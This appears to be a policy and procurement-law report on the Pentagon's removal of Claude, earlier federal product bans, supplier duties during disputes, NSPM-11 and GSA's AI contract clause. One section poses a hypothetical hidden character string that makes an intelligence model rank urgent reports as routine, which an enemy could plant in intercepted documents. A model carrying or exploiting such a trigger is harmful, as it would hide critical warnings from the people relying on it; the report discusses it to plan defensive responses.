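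Michael said in September that the transition had "been great." He reported that people using the Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Some officials were less satisfied with the tools on unclassified networks. One told Vincent that GenAI.mil could not build agents or connect to an email inbox. The official said a personal Claude subscription at home could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This doesn't show that Claude is the better model, because the two sets of tools had very different permissions. It does point to the risk, in any removal, that employees may move government work to personal accounts the agency cannot see, though the official did not say whether the work at home was government business.

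### Conflicting accounts of the finish

On September 10, two weeks after the original deadline, Michael estimated that "about 90%" of the move was complete. He said all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved months earlier and that the rest would be done by the end of the month.

The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24, summarizes the report and attributes the delay in removing Claude to its presence in several systems, including Maven.

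| | Michael, September 10 | BBC, October 5, as summarized by iNews24 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | About 90% had moved | Use had stopped |
| Maven | Moved months earlier | Had carried Claude; no date given for its removal |
| Finish | Expected by the end of September | About two months later than planned |

The accounts conflict if Maven was one of the systems that caused the delay. But both could be right if Maven's users had switched to other models while some part of the system stayed connected to Claude. The "two months" also looks too long, since October 5 was less than six weeks after August 27.

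Michael did not explain what he was counting. If, for example, 40 systems used Claude and Maven sent 90% of the requests, moving Maven alone would complete 90% of the transition measured by requests but only 2.5% measured by systems. The other 39 systems, each with its own connections, might take longer. Michael also had an interest in reporting success, since he had written the risk memo that the Pentagon was defending in court.

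Neither account gives the number of contractors that certified they had removed Anthropic's products or explains what happened at the NSA. If the NSA's classified contract went ahead, the Defense Department may still have been using Anthropic's technology after it had reportedly stopped.

On this evidence, the Pentagon missed the August 27 and September 2 dates. It may have met the September 29 deadline or missed it by a few days. Going by Michael's own estimate, the six months Hegseth announced were not enough, even though the Pentagon had agreements with three replacement suppliers and the old supplier had offered to help.

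### Why civilian agencies could stop within days

Several civilian agencies cut off Claude on the day of the president's order or within about a week. They had less to remove, because most civilian offices had at most about six months to build the model into their work under the General Services Administration's agreement. That agreement, which offered Claude across all three branches of government, dated from August 2025, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California.

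Civilian agencies could also drop Claude more easily because none of them was using it to process intelligence in a war. An administrator can take one model off a shared platform in minutes, and employees who used it to draft letters can pick another from the same menu or write the letters themselves.

These fast cutoffs were also less complete than the Pentagon's removal was supposed to be. Blocking a website or suspending an account stops staff from using the model directly, but Claude may remain in a contractor's software. Some agencies had only paused their use, and some agencies named in the California case took no relevant action. The president's order contained the word "immediately" but set no procedure for checking compliance.

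### Three earlier removals

Federal agencies had already removed other products on security grounds. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Binding Operational Directive 17-01 gave them 30 days to find the products, 60 days to write a removal plan and 90 days to begin carrying it out. By mid-November, 96 of 102 agencies had reported back, and about 15% of those had found Kaspersky software.

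The directive was manageable partly because it left out the hardest cases, which were national security systems and Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Congress covered both with a broader ban that took effect on October 1, 2018, more than a year after the directive. Agencies could also replace the software easily because many companies sell similar antivirus programs.

The removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment was more like the Claude case. Section 889 of the defense act for fiscal year 2019 barred agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from these Chinese companies after one year. After two years, it also barred agencies from signing contracts with companies that used the equipment in important parts of their own systems, even if they used it only for non-government work. Contractors had two years' notice of this second ban, but the government published the detailed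 rule on July 14, 2020, only 30 days before it took effect. The Pentagon then needed a temporary waiver, which lasted until September 30.

Under Section 889, agency heads could grant temporary waivers, and applicants had to describe the banned equipment in their systems and provide a plan to phase it out. Other companies faced weaker checks. They had to make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they used, but the rule expressly did not require an audit, so a company with poor records could honestly report that it knew of no banned equipment.

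TikTok was easier to remove. In February 2023 the White House budget office gave agencies 30 days to remove the app from government devices and block traffic to it. Most offices had no official use for TikTok, so they did not need a substitute. Agencies that manage their phones centrally can delete an app from all of them at once and see which ones still have it. Even so, an inspector general found in late 2023 that the Internal Revenue Service had not blocked TikTok on some devices that its criminal investigators used.

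| Product | Time allowed | Ease of replacement | How agencies checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky software | 90 days to begin; full ban after about a year | Easy | Agencies reported to Homeland Security | Most agencies reported within two months |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | One year for purchases, two for contractors' own use | Often hard | Contractors' statements, with no audit required | The Pentagon needed a waiver |
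| TikTok | 30 days | Usually unnecessary | Central control of devices and networks | Quick to order, with some gaps later |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Six months, later about seven | Hard on classified networks | Contractors' reports and certifications | Missed the first two dates; reported stop in early October |

The length of the deadline does not by itself explain how these four removals turned out. Section 889 allowed the most time and still led to a last-minute waiver, while agencies could delete TikTok from most phones within 30 days. The removals also differed in many other ways, and four cases are too few to show exactly how much each difference mattered.

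### What makes a deadline credible

The Kaspersky directive sensibly had agencies find the product first, then plan its removal, and then start removing it. The Pentagon announced a final date for Claude before contractors had reported where they used it. An agency that can't wait for an inventory could block new uses immediately, give every office and contractor 30 days to report existing ones, and set a removal date for each group of systems on day 45. That would have been more convincing than one date for every system, because removing a chatbot used for memos takes less time than removing a connection to a classified database.

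The deadline also has to leave time for the replacement's security review. Under the durations assumed earlier for a medium-sized agency, changing models takes about 20 weeks if the replacement is already authorized and 28 weeks if it isn't. The Pentagon allowed 180 days, or just under 26 weeks. Under these assumptions, an office with an authorized second model could finish more than five weeks early, but an office without one would miss the deadline even if it started on the first day. Some contractors had 54 days, slightly less than the eight weeks assumed for rewriting prompts and connectors alone.

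Offices without a replacement will ask for exemptions. Each exemption should cover a named function, have its own end date and require the office to report progress on the alternative. Publishing the number of exemptions, even if the details are secret, would let Congress see whether they are undermining the deadline. Moving the date for everyone gives extra time to offices that do not need it and leads them to expect further extensions, though it may look simpler than judging requests one by one.

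Someone also has to check that the product is gone. Contractors' certifications have some force, because a knowingly false one can expose a company to penalties under the False Claims Act, but they cannot reveal a use that the contractor never found. If a model runs on the supplier's servers, technicians can cancel the access keys, block the connection and check the network logs for failed requests. If it is installed on an isolated classified network, they have to find and delete the copies. Anthropic could not have confirmed that the Pentagon had removed Claude, because it cannot directly see how the department uses the model.

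A trial shutoff of a few days, about a month before the deadline, would reveal any overlooked uses of Claude and replacements that do not work, and leave time to fix them.

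## When the supplier wants to stop

Anthropic offered to keep serving the Pentagon until other models were ready. A supplier that wants to leave early usually has no right to do so. Only the government can terminate for convenience or exercise option years, so a company that signs up for a base year and four option years may have to supply its model for five years at the agreed prices, plus six months if the contract includes the extension clause.

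### The duty to keep working during a dispute

A supplier that believes a private customer is using its model for a purpose the license forbids might suspend the account until the misuse ends. When the customer is a federal agency, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.233-1 Disputes* (2014) requires the supplier to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is over, and to comply with the contracting officer's decisions in the meantime. The government's standard terms for commercial purchases incorporate this clause.

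The basic version of the disputes clause covers disputes "arising under" the contract, and Alternate I also covers disputes "relating to" it. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 33 Protests, Disputes, and Appeals* (2025), a claim arises under a contract if another clause provides the relief the supplier wants. For example, an agency that orders extra work under a changes clause owes a price adjustment, so a dispute over the amount arises under the contract. If no other clause offers a remedy, the claim only relates to the contract.

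A supplier whose license the agency has violated may have a claim of the latter kind, and could argue that the basic version lets it stop work. Stopping work on that basis is dangerous, because the supplier will have defaulted if it is wrong.

DFARS's *233.215 Contract clauses* (2026) requires defense contracting officers to use Alternate I for aircraft, warships, missile systems and related electronics, and whenever they determine that continued performance is vital to national security or to public health and welfare. The NASA FAR Supplement's *1833.215 Contract clause* adds essential services that NASA could not practicably buy elsewhere in time. An agency with only one usable model meets that standard more easily than an agency with a second, tested model, so dependence on a supplier helps justify using Alternate I.

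### GSA's bar on revoking a license

GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) closes much of the gap in the basic disputes clause. Paragraph (w) changes the terms of any license agreement that comes with a commercial product bought under a GSA contract. The supplier or licensor may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend any rights granted to the Government" unless the contract allows it. A supplier that thinks the agency has broken the license must file a claim and keep performing.

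Paragraph (w) ranks above the license in the clause's order of precedence, so an agency can ignore a license term that lets the supplier suspend accounts for misuse. GSA uses the same wording in another clause, 552.232-78.

Outside GSA contracts, an attached license may still take precedence over some of the standard terms. The Environmental Protection Agency complained in a 2021 rulemaking that both sides were spending time and money rewriting licenses as a result.

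A supplier could still argue that the duty to continue performing in GSA's clause has only the narrower scope of the disputes paragraph, because it applies "as set forth in" that paragraph. This argument would probably fail, because the ban on revoking rights is in a separate sentence with no such limit. The exception for rights that the contract allows is more useful, because a supplier that wants to be able to pause its model in a safety emergency can negotiate for that right before signing.

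### What the supplier can do instead

The supplier's main remedy is a written claim to the contracting officer. The supplier must certify that any claim for more than $100,000 is made in good faith. The officer then has 60 days to decide or to name a date for the decision. If the officer does neither, the supplier can treat the claim as denied and go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims.

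In the claim, the supplier can ask for money, a change to the contract or an interpretation of its terms, so it could seek a ruling that its license forbids a particular use. Getting the use stopped is much harder, because GSA's terms permit an injunction against the government only when a statute explicitly provides for one. The supplier may win its case and be awarded interest long after the use it objected to has ended.

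If the supplier cuts off the model anyway, the agency can terminate for cause and may charge the supplier for a more expensive replacement. The supplier also risks an exclusion order. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. But now that the D.C. Circuit has upheld Anthropic's exclusion, American companies have to take the threat of exclusion seriously. The 17 former officials who asked the court to reconsider warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors," Vincent reported.

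### Model makers outside these rules

The disputes clause binds the company that signed the government contract. When that company is an integrator, it has to keep its product working even if the model's maker leaves, and it might be in breach because of a decision it could not prevent.

GSA's paragraph (w) can reach further because it becomes part of the license agreement. If a reseller holds the GSA contract and passes the maker's license on to the agency, the agency can argue that the maker, as licensor, may not revoke the license. The maker could reply that it never agreed to GSA's terms. If an integrator provides the model only through its own product and passes no license on, the agency cannot make this argument.

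A September notice in the Federal Register (2010) described intellectual property as an area in which the government deals directly with subcontractors, who grant it license rights. That helps an agency that has a copy of the software. But a right to use software does not include a right to have someone else run it on their servers, which is what most agencies need from a large model.

The disputes rules in FAR Part 33 apply only to contracts that the FAR covers, which don't include other transaction agreements. A supplier with one of these agreements may be free to suspend service during a dispute unless the agreement forbids it.

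| How the agency gets the model | Must the maker keep working during a dispute? | Does GSA's bar on revoking apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract with the maker, outside GSA | Yes, at least for disputes arising under the contract | No |
| GSA Schedule order from the maker | Yes | Yes |
| GSA Schedule order from a reseller | Only the reseller clearly must | Arguably, through the maker's license |
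| Integrator's product | Only the integrator must | Only if a license from the maker reaches the agency |
| Other transaction agreement | Only if the agreement requires it | Only if the agreement includes it |

The Pentagon bought its best-known models through other transaction agreements and integrators, where the ordinary duties are weakest.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 can reach a model maker that has no government contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains the Act's main powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The government can place a "rated order," which a company must fill before its other orders. An AI company short of computing capacity would have to serve the military before its commercial customers. Defense agencies use this power regularly,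 including for software.

Under the act, the president can also require any capable company to accept and perform a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since. A company that disobeys an order under the act can face criminal penalties.

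Pentagon officials threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act on February 24, 2026, saying they could use its software without the company's agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Experts quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* called this unprecedented. The government had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday, Lawfare reported, so no court has ruled on it.

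The strength of the government's case would have depended on what it demanded. If it wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits on its use, it could argue that it was changing only the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that it sells no unrestricted Claude to anyone, and that the act does not clearly authorize the government to order a product a company does not make. Under the implementing rules, a company may normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

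An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts are also skeptical when the executive branch claims vast powers under ambiguous statutes, and a company might argue that its training choices are protected speech. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, although the government had relied on a much weaker statute.

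A supplier that simply wants to stop serving the government is in a weaker position than Anthropic was. It already makes the product and has sold it on known terms, so it can raise few of these objections to an order for six more months of the same service. Its position improves if it withdraws the model from every customer, because it can then say it no longer supplies the item.

The act's powers are temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that Congress moved their expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. Stopgap legislation that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in August moved it again, to December 11. The president signed the legislation in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Without another extension, the government will within days lose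 the power to issue new compulsory orders. A pending House bill would restructure the act (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, is meant to deny AI suppliers the choice to stop. Section 2(c) directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company or adversary can disable, degrade, materially modify or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions.

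The requirement concerns a company's "capability," which makes it stricter than requiring a promise. A supplier that hosts a model on its own servers can still switch it off, even if a contract forbids it. Meeting the requirement literally would mean installing a copy on servers the supplier cannot reach. Anthropic, the company at the center of the dispute, submitted evidence that Claude already ran this way on the Pentagon's systems, so it appears to have met this requirement before the rule existed.

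The directive's phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes directly after "materially modify," so it might apply only to modifications. In that case, no company would be allowed to have the ability to disable a system, even with permission. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies the approval condition to disabling and degrading as well. That reading makes more sense, since the government may want a supplier's help to shut down a faulty model. Neither document names the official who gives approval or sets a deadline for a reply.

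It is also unclear whether a company "prevents use" when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks or limits the model's use by contract. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* treats restrictions on use as the memorandum's main target, and Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was "no other interpretation" than that the memorandum came from the Anthropic dispute. But section 2 does not mention usage restrictions, and it requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law. A supplier could argue that refusing to conduct unlawful surveillance supports that policy.

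Under section 3(b), the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads responsible for national security systems must direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. The memorandum does not define a pattern, but a single outage or disagreement should not be enough. Officials may terminate for default or convenience, as far as the law permits, so the ordinary limits on default terminations still apply.

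The order also covers contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. Read literally, it could require the Pentagon to end an integrator's whole contract to remove one model. If the contract lists the model separately, a partial termination would be the sensible way to comply.

Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to one year when a relationship is necessary for national security. Examples include urgent operations, testing, sharing threat intelligence and mission-critical applications. They must personally report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. The text does not forbid a second exception when the first expires, so an agency could keep a barred supplier for years if it kept finding the supplier necessary.

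The threat of termination works on companies that want to keep their government business, but it is weak against a supplier that wants to leave. Termination releases that supplier from the contract and takes the model away from its users, which section 2(c) is meant to prevent. The government's real protection in that case is another supplier. Section 4(a) gave defense and intelligence agencies until October 3 to update their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several companies.

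### What the government has issued since

The memorandum instructs officials and does not itself bind suppliers. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration would have to carry it out contract by contract. She said she was "waiting to see what that looks like in a clause." Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, also thought its effect would depend on the contracts officials wrote.

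By early December 2026, no clause implementing section 2(c) had become public. The Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on AI purchases in October. But *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the guidance's purpose as supporting the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality," which concern bias in a model's answers. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, so agencies may have received instructions that suppliers without clearances cannot see.

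Until a clause exists, the government relies mainly on the older duties to continue performance. Shanahan suggested that the administration could cite the new policy to cancel Anthropic's contracts again if it lost in court, but Tillipman thought this was unlikely to succeed legally.

### The case for each side

A commander who plans around a model needs to know it will stay available. If the supplier shuts it off while analysts are sorting warnings of an attack, people may die before anyone can restore it, and the supplier's staff cannot see what the model is doing at that moment. An enemy who steals the supplier's credentials, or threatens the employee who holds them, could also use a remote off switch to disable an army's software without attacking the army. Finally, elected governments, not companies, answer to the public for military decisions.

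In an essay, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, defends the memorandum's approach as a way for the government to manage its dependence on technology it does not own. He describes the standard as requiring systems that users can cut off the moment they go wrong. In a separate essay, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports the emphasis on human accountability but questions whether people will trust this White House to apply it. EPIC is harsher, writing that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

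The developer's case for being allowed to stop is that it knows things about the model that the agency does not. It sees failures across thousands of customers, while each customer sees only its own. It can test the model in ways that an agency without access to the weights cannot, and a newer model may expose a weakness in the old one. The official who receives its warning may have strong reasons to doubt it, such as an operation in progress or a deadline. If the developer is right but cannot act, its product will cause the harm it predicted.

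The Anthropic dispute does not show which danger is greater, because the company did not cut off a deployed model and the disagreement was about permitted uses rather than a newly discovered defect.

### A serious flaw that the supplier wants fixed today

In the earlier example, the intelligence center's model finds 285 of the 300 urgent reports that arrive each day. At 9 a.m. the supplier's engineers discover that a short string of characters, hidden anywhere in a report, makes the model rank that report as routine. An enemy who learned the string could plant it in documents that the center was likely to intercept. The supplier wants every customer to stop using the model by that evening.

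The commander has to compare a certain loss from stopping with a possible loss from continuing. Assume that a successful attack would hide all 285 urgent reports for a day and would not affect the fallback. Stopping is then better if the chance of an attack that day is higher than the number of reports lost by switching, divided by 285:

| Fallback | Urgent reports lost each day by stopping | Stop if the chance of attack exceeds |
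|---|---|---|
| Second model | 15 | 5% |
| Older software with analysts | 45 | 16% |
| Older software alone | 225 | 79% |

Given the same warning, a center with a second model should stop even if the risk is small, while a center with only its old keyword filter should continue unless an attack is likely. The supplier does not know which kind of center it is dealing with, which is the best argument for leaving the decision to the commander. However, the figures are based on all reports being equally valuable, and an enemy would choose to hide the worst news.

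The supplier could also reveal the string, so that technicians can search incoming reports for it and send any matches to an analyst. This is better than running the model unchanged or stopping it, and it might take an hour and cost the center almost nothing. The supplier would have to trust the center with the details, and the center would need someone who can use them. This would not work for a flaw without a recognizable trigger, such as a tendency to mislead users unpredictably.

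The supplier's power to act alone depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on an isolated military network, the supplier can only call the government. If it runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier could cut off access, but GSA's terms would forbid that if they applied, and section 2(c) calls for contracts that also forbid it. Fixing the model for commercial customers first is also risky, because an attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the fix while the government's copy is still vulnerable.

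If the commander refuses or does not answer, the supplier could file a contract claim, but even a first decision could take 60 days. The supplier might also take its concern to Congress, but an executive order of November 20, 2026, complicates that. According to Crowell & Moring, the order requires contractors to immediately notify the White House and the contracting agency of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged.

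NSPM-11 is weakest here. It defines "AI incident response," including the detection and repair of technical malfunctions, but never uses the term in its instructions. It does not require suppliers to report flaws or officials to respond to those reports. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Reporting duties would help, but the supplier also needs a named official who can order a halt and must reply within hours. With such an official in place, the better argument is for leaving control of shutdown with the commander. Without one, a rule against disabling a model can leave a known danger running because no one responded to the supplier.

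### Routine retirement of an old model

AI companies also withdraw models for ordinary business reasons. Few customers still want an old version, and it occupies servers that could run a newer one. Suppose a license lets the supplier retire a version on 60 days' notice. Under the earlier assumptions, an agency needs 20 weeks to move to a model that already has security authorization, so it would be without a model for more than 11 weeks.

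GSA's terms give some protection. After award, a supplier may not make material changes to its license, including changes that lower the overall level of service, unless both sides sign a modification. But this rule covers only changes to the terms, so it does not prevent retirement on 60 days' notice if the original license already permitted it.

The description of what the agency bought then matters because it ranks above everything else in the contract. If it specifies a particular version for 12 months, the agency can insist on that version despite the retirement term. If the description is "access to the supplier's current models," the supplier can replace one version with another and may owe nothing more. For a national security system, a significant replacement would also count under section 2(c) as a modification that needs approval.

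An agency can often resolve this by paying the supplier more to continue. Suppose the supplier would spend $400,000 a month to keep the old version running for one agency that pays $250,000. The agency could cover the $150,000 monthly difference for three months, a total of $450,000, while it finishes its tests. A supplier has little reason to refuse if the payment also covers what it could have earned by using the servers elsewhere.

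A retired model that the agency holds on its own servers may keep working until the license ends. But the supplier will no longer fix it, and an agency that runs it for years may have security holes that newer versions do not.

### Insolvency

A supplier that cannot pay for electricity will stop providing its service, whatever its contract requires, and its customers may get little warning. Larger non-commercial contracts usually require a supplier to notify the contracting officer within five days of entering bankruptcy, but a standard commercial contract may have no such requirement.

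Bankruptcy law lets a failing company, with the court's approval, keep the contracts it wants and reject the others. Rejection counts as a breach, but the agency normally has to seek its damages alongside the other creditors. If the agency wants to terminate the contract, it may need the court's permission, because bankruptcy generally stops customers and creditors from taking the company's property, which can include its contracts.

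Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a customer keep using licensed intellectual property after a bankrupt supplier rejects the license, as long as the customer keeps paying. This is valuable to an agency that has a working copy of the model. The section does not require the supplier to run servers or repair faults, so it offers little to an agency that reaches the model over the internet.

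Another company may buy the supplier's business and want to continue the service. Under GSA's terms, the supplier generally cannot assign its license agreement without the government's approval. An agency can therefore refuse a buyer it considers a security risk, but must then find another model immediately.

Prepayment increases the loss. An agency that paid $12 million for a year of service and lost the service after four months would have a claim for $8 million. If creditors received 10 cents on the dollar, it would recover $800,000. An agency that paid monthly in advance would have at most $1 million at stake.

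## Writing exit terms before the contract is signed

An agency has the most bargaining power over exit terms while several companies are still competing for the contract. Once the agency relies on one company's model to read most of its claims, that company can charge more for help with leaving. The standard commercial termination paragraph does not separate stopping use from ending the service, so the agency should make them two separate events before signing. A manager can then halt a faulty function within an hour, while the supplier keeps the account open, preserves the data and helps a successor for months.

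### What the White House budget office asks for

OMB's April 2025 purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, covers solicitations issued since about the start of October 2025, except those for national security systems. It requires agencies to guard against lock-in with contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear licensing and pricing. If an agency decides not to extend a contract, it must work with the supplier to carry out any terms on continued access to data and to products made from it. This requirement helps only if the contract includes such terms, and the memorandum sets no minimum wind-down period.

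The rule on decommissioning costs comes from a July 2025 executive order on ideological bias in AI. New contracts for large language models must make the supplier pay those costs if the agency terminates for noncompliance after giving the supplier a reasonable time to fix the problem. OMB's December 2025 guidance, M-26-04, tells agencies how to carry out the order. According to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a software trade group, agencies must ensure that their contracts address two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." An agency cannot use this rule to recover its costs if it drops a model because of an exclusion order or because the supplier has retired the model.

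### GSA's clause, from draft to deviation

GSA turned these policies into contract language in clause 552.239-7001. It released a draft on March 6, 2026, and a heavily revised version on June 17.

| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| License | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Irrevocable, for the purposes and scope of the contract |
| Refusals based on supplier policy | Forbidden | Apparently allowed again |
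| Access to a successor model before the old one goes | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | The same periods, plus 30 days' notice |
| Data export | Open, machine-readable formats | Open or standard formats, plus migration tools |
| Deletion when the contract ends | Required unless the government directs otherwise | Required unless the contracting officer directs otherwise |
| Suspending use | Allowed until the supplier fixes performance problems | Kept |
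| Decommissioning costs | Supplier pays after a termination for cause over bias | Supplier pays only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a cap |
| Changing these terms in one order | Both sides could agree on changes to most of them | Contracting officer's written authorization |

The March license, in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given civilian buyers much the same freedom the Pentagon was demanding from Anthropic. It would have barred the model from refusing a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies," but would not have required the supplier to retrain it.

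Lawyers disagree about whether the June version of the clause kept the ban on refusals. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list it among the provisions that stayed largely the same. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) report that it was removed. The second account is more likely to be right. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* goes through the rights in the June license without mentioning a ban on refusals. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) doesn't mention one either, although it is a 25-page list of objections from companies that would have had good reason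 to oppose a ban.

The narrower license covers only the work that the contract defines, so a supplier could object if the agency used the old model to check a rival's answers during a handover. The agency can prevent this by listing "comparison with a successor system" among the purposes of the contract. The June license also lets authorized contractors, who could include the successor's engineers, use the model.

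GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a deviation from its own regulation. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives October 19 as the effective date and reports that the text includes changes some industry groups had requested. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) says the clause precedes formal rulemaking. New contracts now use the wording, which Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, calls final, but it could still change because GSA (2026) plans to follow its deviations with a full notice and comment period.

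The issued clause contains at least three of the terms that matter for an exit. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes it as combining notice of model changes with access to the successor and tests that the buyer runs. Zava advises private companies to copy that structure and points out that a deprecation notice is not the same as time to evaluate the replacement. For the other terms, contracting officers should work from the issued deviation, since most published legal commentary describes the June draft.

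### Where the clause falls short

Thirty days with a successor model is enough for the four weeks of testing assumed earlier, but not for the 20-week move. An agency that started on the day of the notice would be without a working model for about 16 weeks. The supplier also only has to make a reasonable effort to provide the access. The March draft had the same periods and the same qualifier, although the law firm PilieroMazza called this term far less burdensome than the earlier version.

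The successor in this term is the same supplier's next model. An agency leaving the supplier has to rely on the export and migration terms, which cover data but not engineers' time. The June draft also barred suppliers from imposing extra costs that materially impair the government's ability to move its data. The Coalition objected that suppliers would have to do nonstandard migration work for free. Whether or not that reading is right, an agency that wants more than the supplier's ordinary export button would be wise to set a price for the extra work, because an unpaid supplier has little reason to do it well.

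The right to suspend use also had a gap in the March draft: the government could suspend the system until the supplier fixed its performance, but the paragraph did not pause payments. At $1 million a month, a ten-week suspension would cost the government about $2.3 million.

Decommissioning liability is narrow, and it is capped at a percentage of the contract's value that the contracting officer fills in. If a contract is worth $12 million and connecting a replacement costs $2.2 million, a 5% cap would let the agency recover at most $600,000. The officer would have to set the cap to at least 19% to cover the whole amount. GSA's March draft did not define decommissioning costs, so a supplier could argue that they include removing the old model but not installing a new one.

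The liability may still apply to some unsafe models. The clause's principles require a model to be truthful when users ask for facts, and the benefits agency could argue that a model that invents diagnoses breaks that rule. The Coalition responded that no current model can guarantee accuracy, and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts. It also asked for a fixed period of perhaps 30 or 60 days to correct a problem, since the June draft set none. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the notice requirement as a real improvement for suppliers. The requirement does not have to delay a safety stop, because the agency can suspend use on the first day and argue about money while the supplier works on a correction.

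Many AI features fall outside the clause. The June draft exempted models inside common commercial products, such as word processors, and models that are incidental to the main purchase. It also applied only to GSA's contracts. An agency that buys elsewhere, or through an other transaction agreement, has to add any of the clause's terms it wants to its own contract.

Model makers that supply the government through integrators are again the hardest companies to bind. The June draft set separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and the prime contractor had to pass them down or obtain written confirmation of compliance. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, replied that contractors cannot impose terms on a developer that is not working for them on that contract. It also pointed to an obstacle in the defense act signed in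 December 2025: once the Pentagon publishes a required list of clauses, its officials may not insist on an unlisted one in a subcontract for commercial products or services. If GSA's clause is not on the list, a defense office that orders through GSA may be unable to require the model's maker to give it notice or export help.

Before the award, the agency can ask each bidder to attach the part of its agreement with the model's maker that covers notice, continued access and data. A bidder that cannot produce it may still win, but the agency would know that the wind-down depends on a company that has made no commitment on these points.

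### Deleting the data without losing the handover

The clause requires suppliers to delete all government data and custom work, including backups, when a contract ends, and to certify the deletion. This protects the agency if it no longer trusts the supplier. But the agency can also lose records a successor needs, along with prompts, logs and any version of the model the supplier tuned for it.

Contracting officers can direct otherwise in writing, but an officer who signs a termination notice in an emergency may not think of it until the supplier has certified the deletion. It is safer to put the direction in the contract at the start. For example:

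| Time after the last day of service | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Supplier blocks new use and suspends all deletion |
| By day 10 | Supplier delivers a full export, with an index |
| By day 30 | Agency loads the export into another system and checks it |
| Day 30 | Contracting officer accepts the export or lists what is missing |
| Within 15 days of acceptance | Supplier deletes its working copies |
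| Within 90 days of acceptance | Remaining backups expire, and supplier certifies deletion |

The third step matters most because a file can open correctly and still be useless, for instance if it contains 40,000 answers but not the applications they belong to. The check should include rebuilding a few hundred complete cases.

The schedule should also cover the case where the officer neither accepts nor rejects the export by day 60. The supplier should then warn the officer and the program manager in writing, and delete nothing for another 30 days. Without a limit on the wait, a forgotten contract could leave sensitive records on a former supplier's servers for years.

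Suppliers' objections to the deletion term are partly fair. The Coalition noted that cloud companies keep backups on fixed cycles and cannot purge every copy on demand, and that a court order may bar them from deleting some records. The 90-day step gives the backups time to expire. If a legal hold applies, the supplier can identify the affected records and the reason for the hold, and keep those records encrypted and unused until it ends.

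The contract should state that these duties survive both expiration and termination. Otherwise a supplier could cite the order to stop work immediately as a reason not to perform them. An agency should also put its exit terms in the schedule of supplies and services, where GSA placed its clause, so that they prevail over conflicting terms in a supplier's license.

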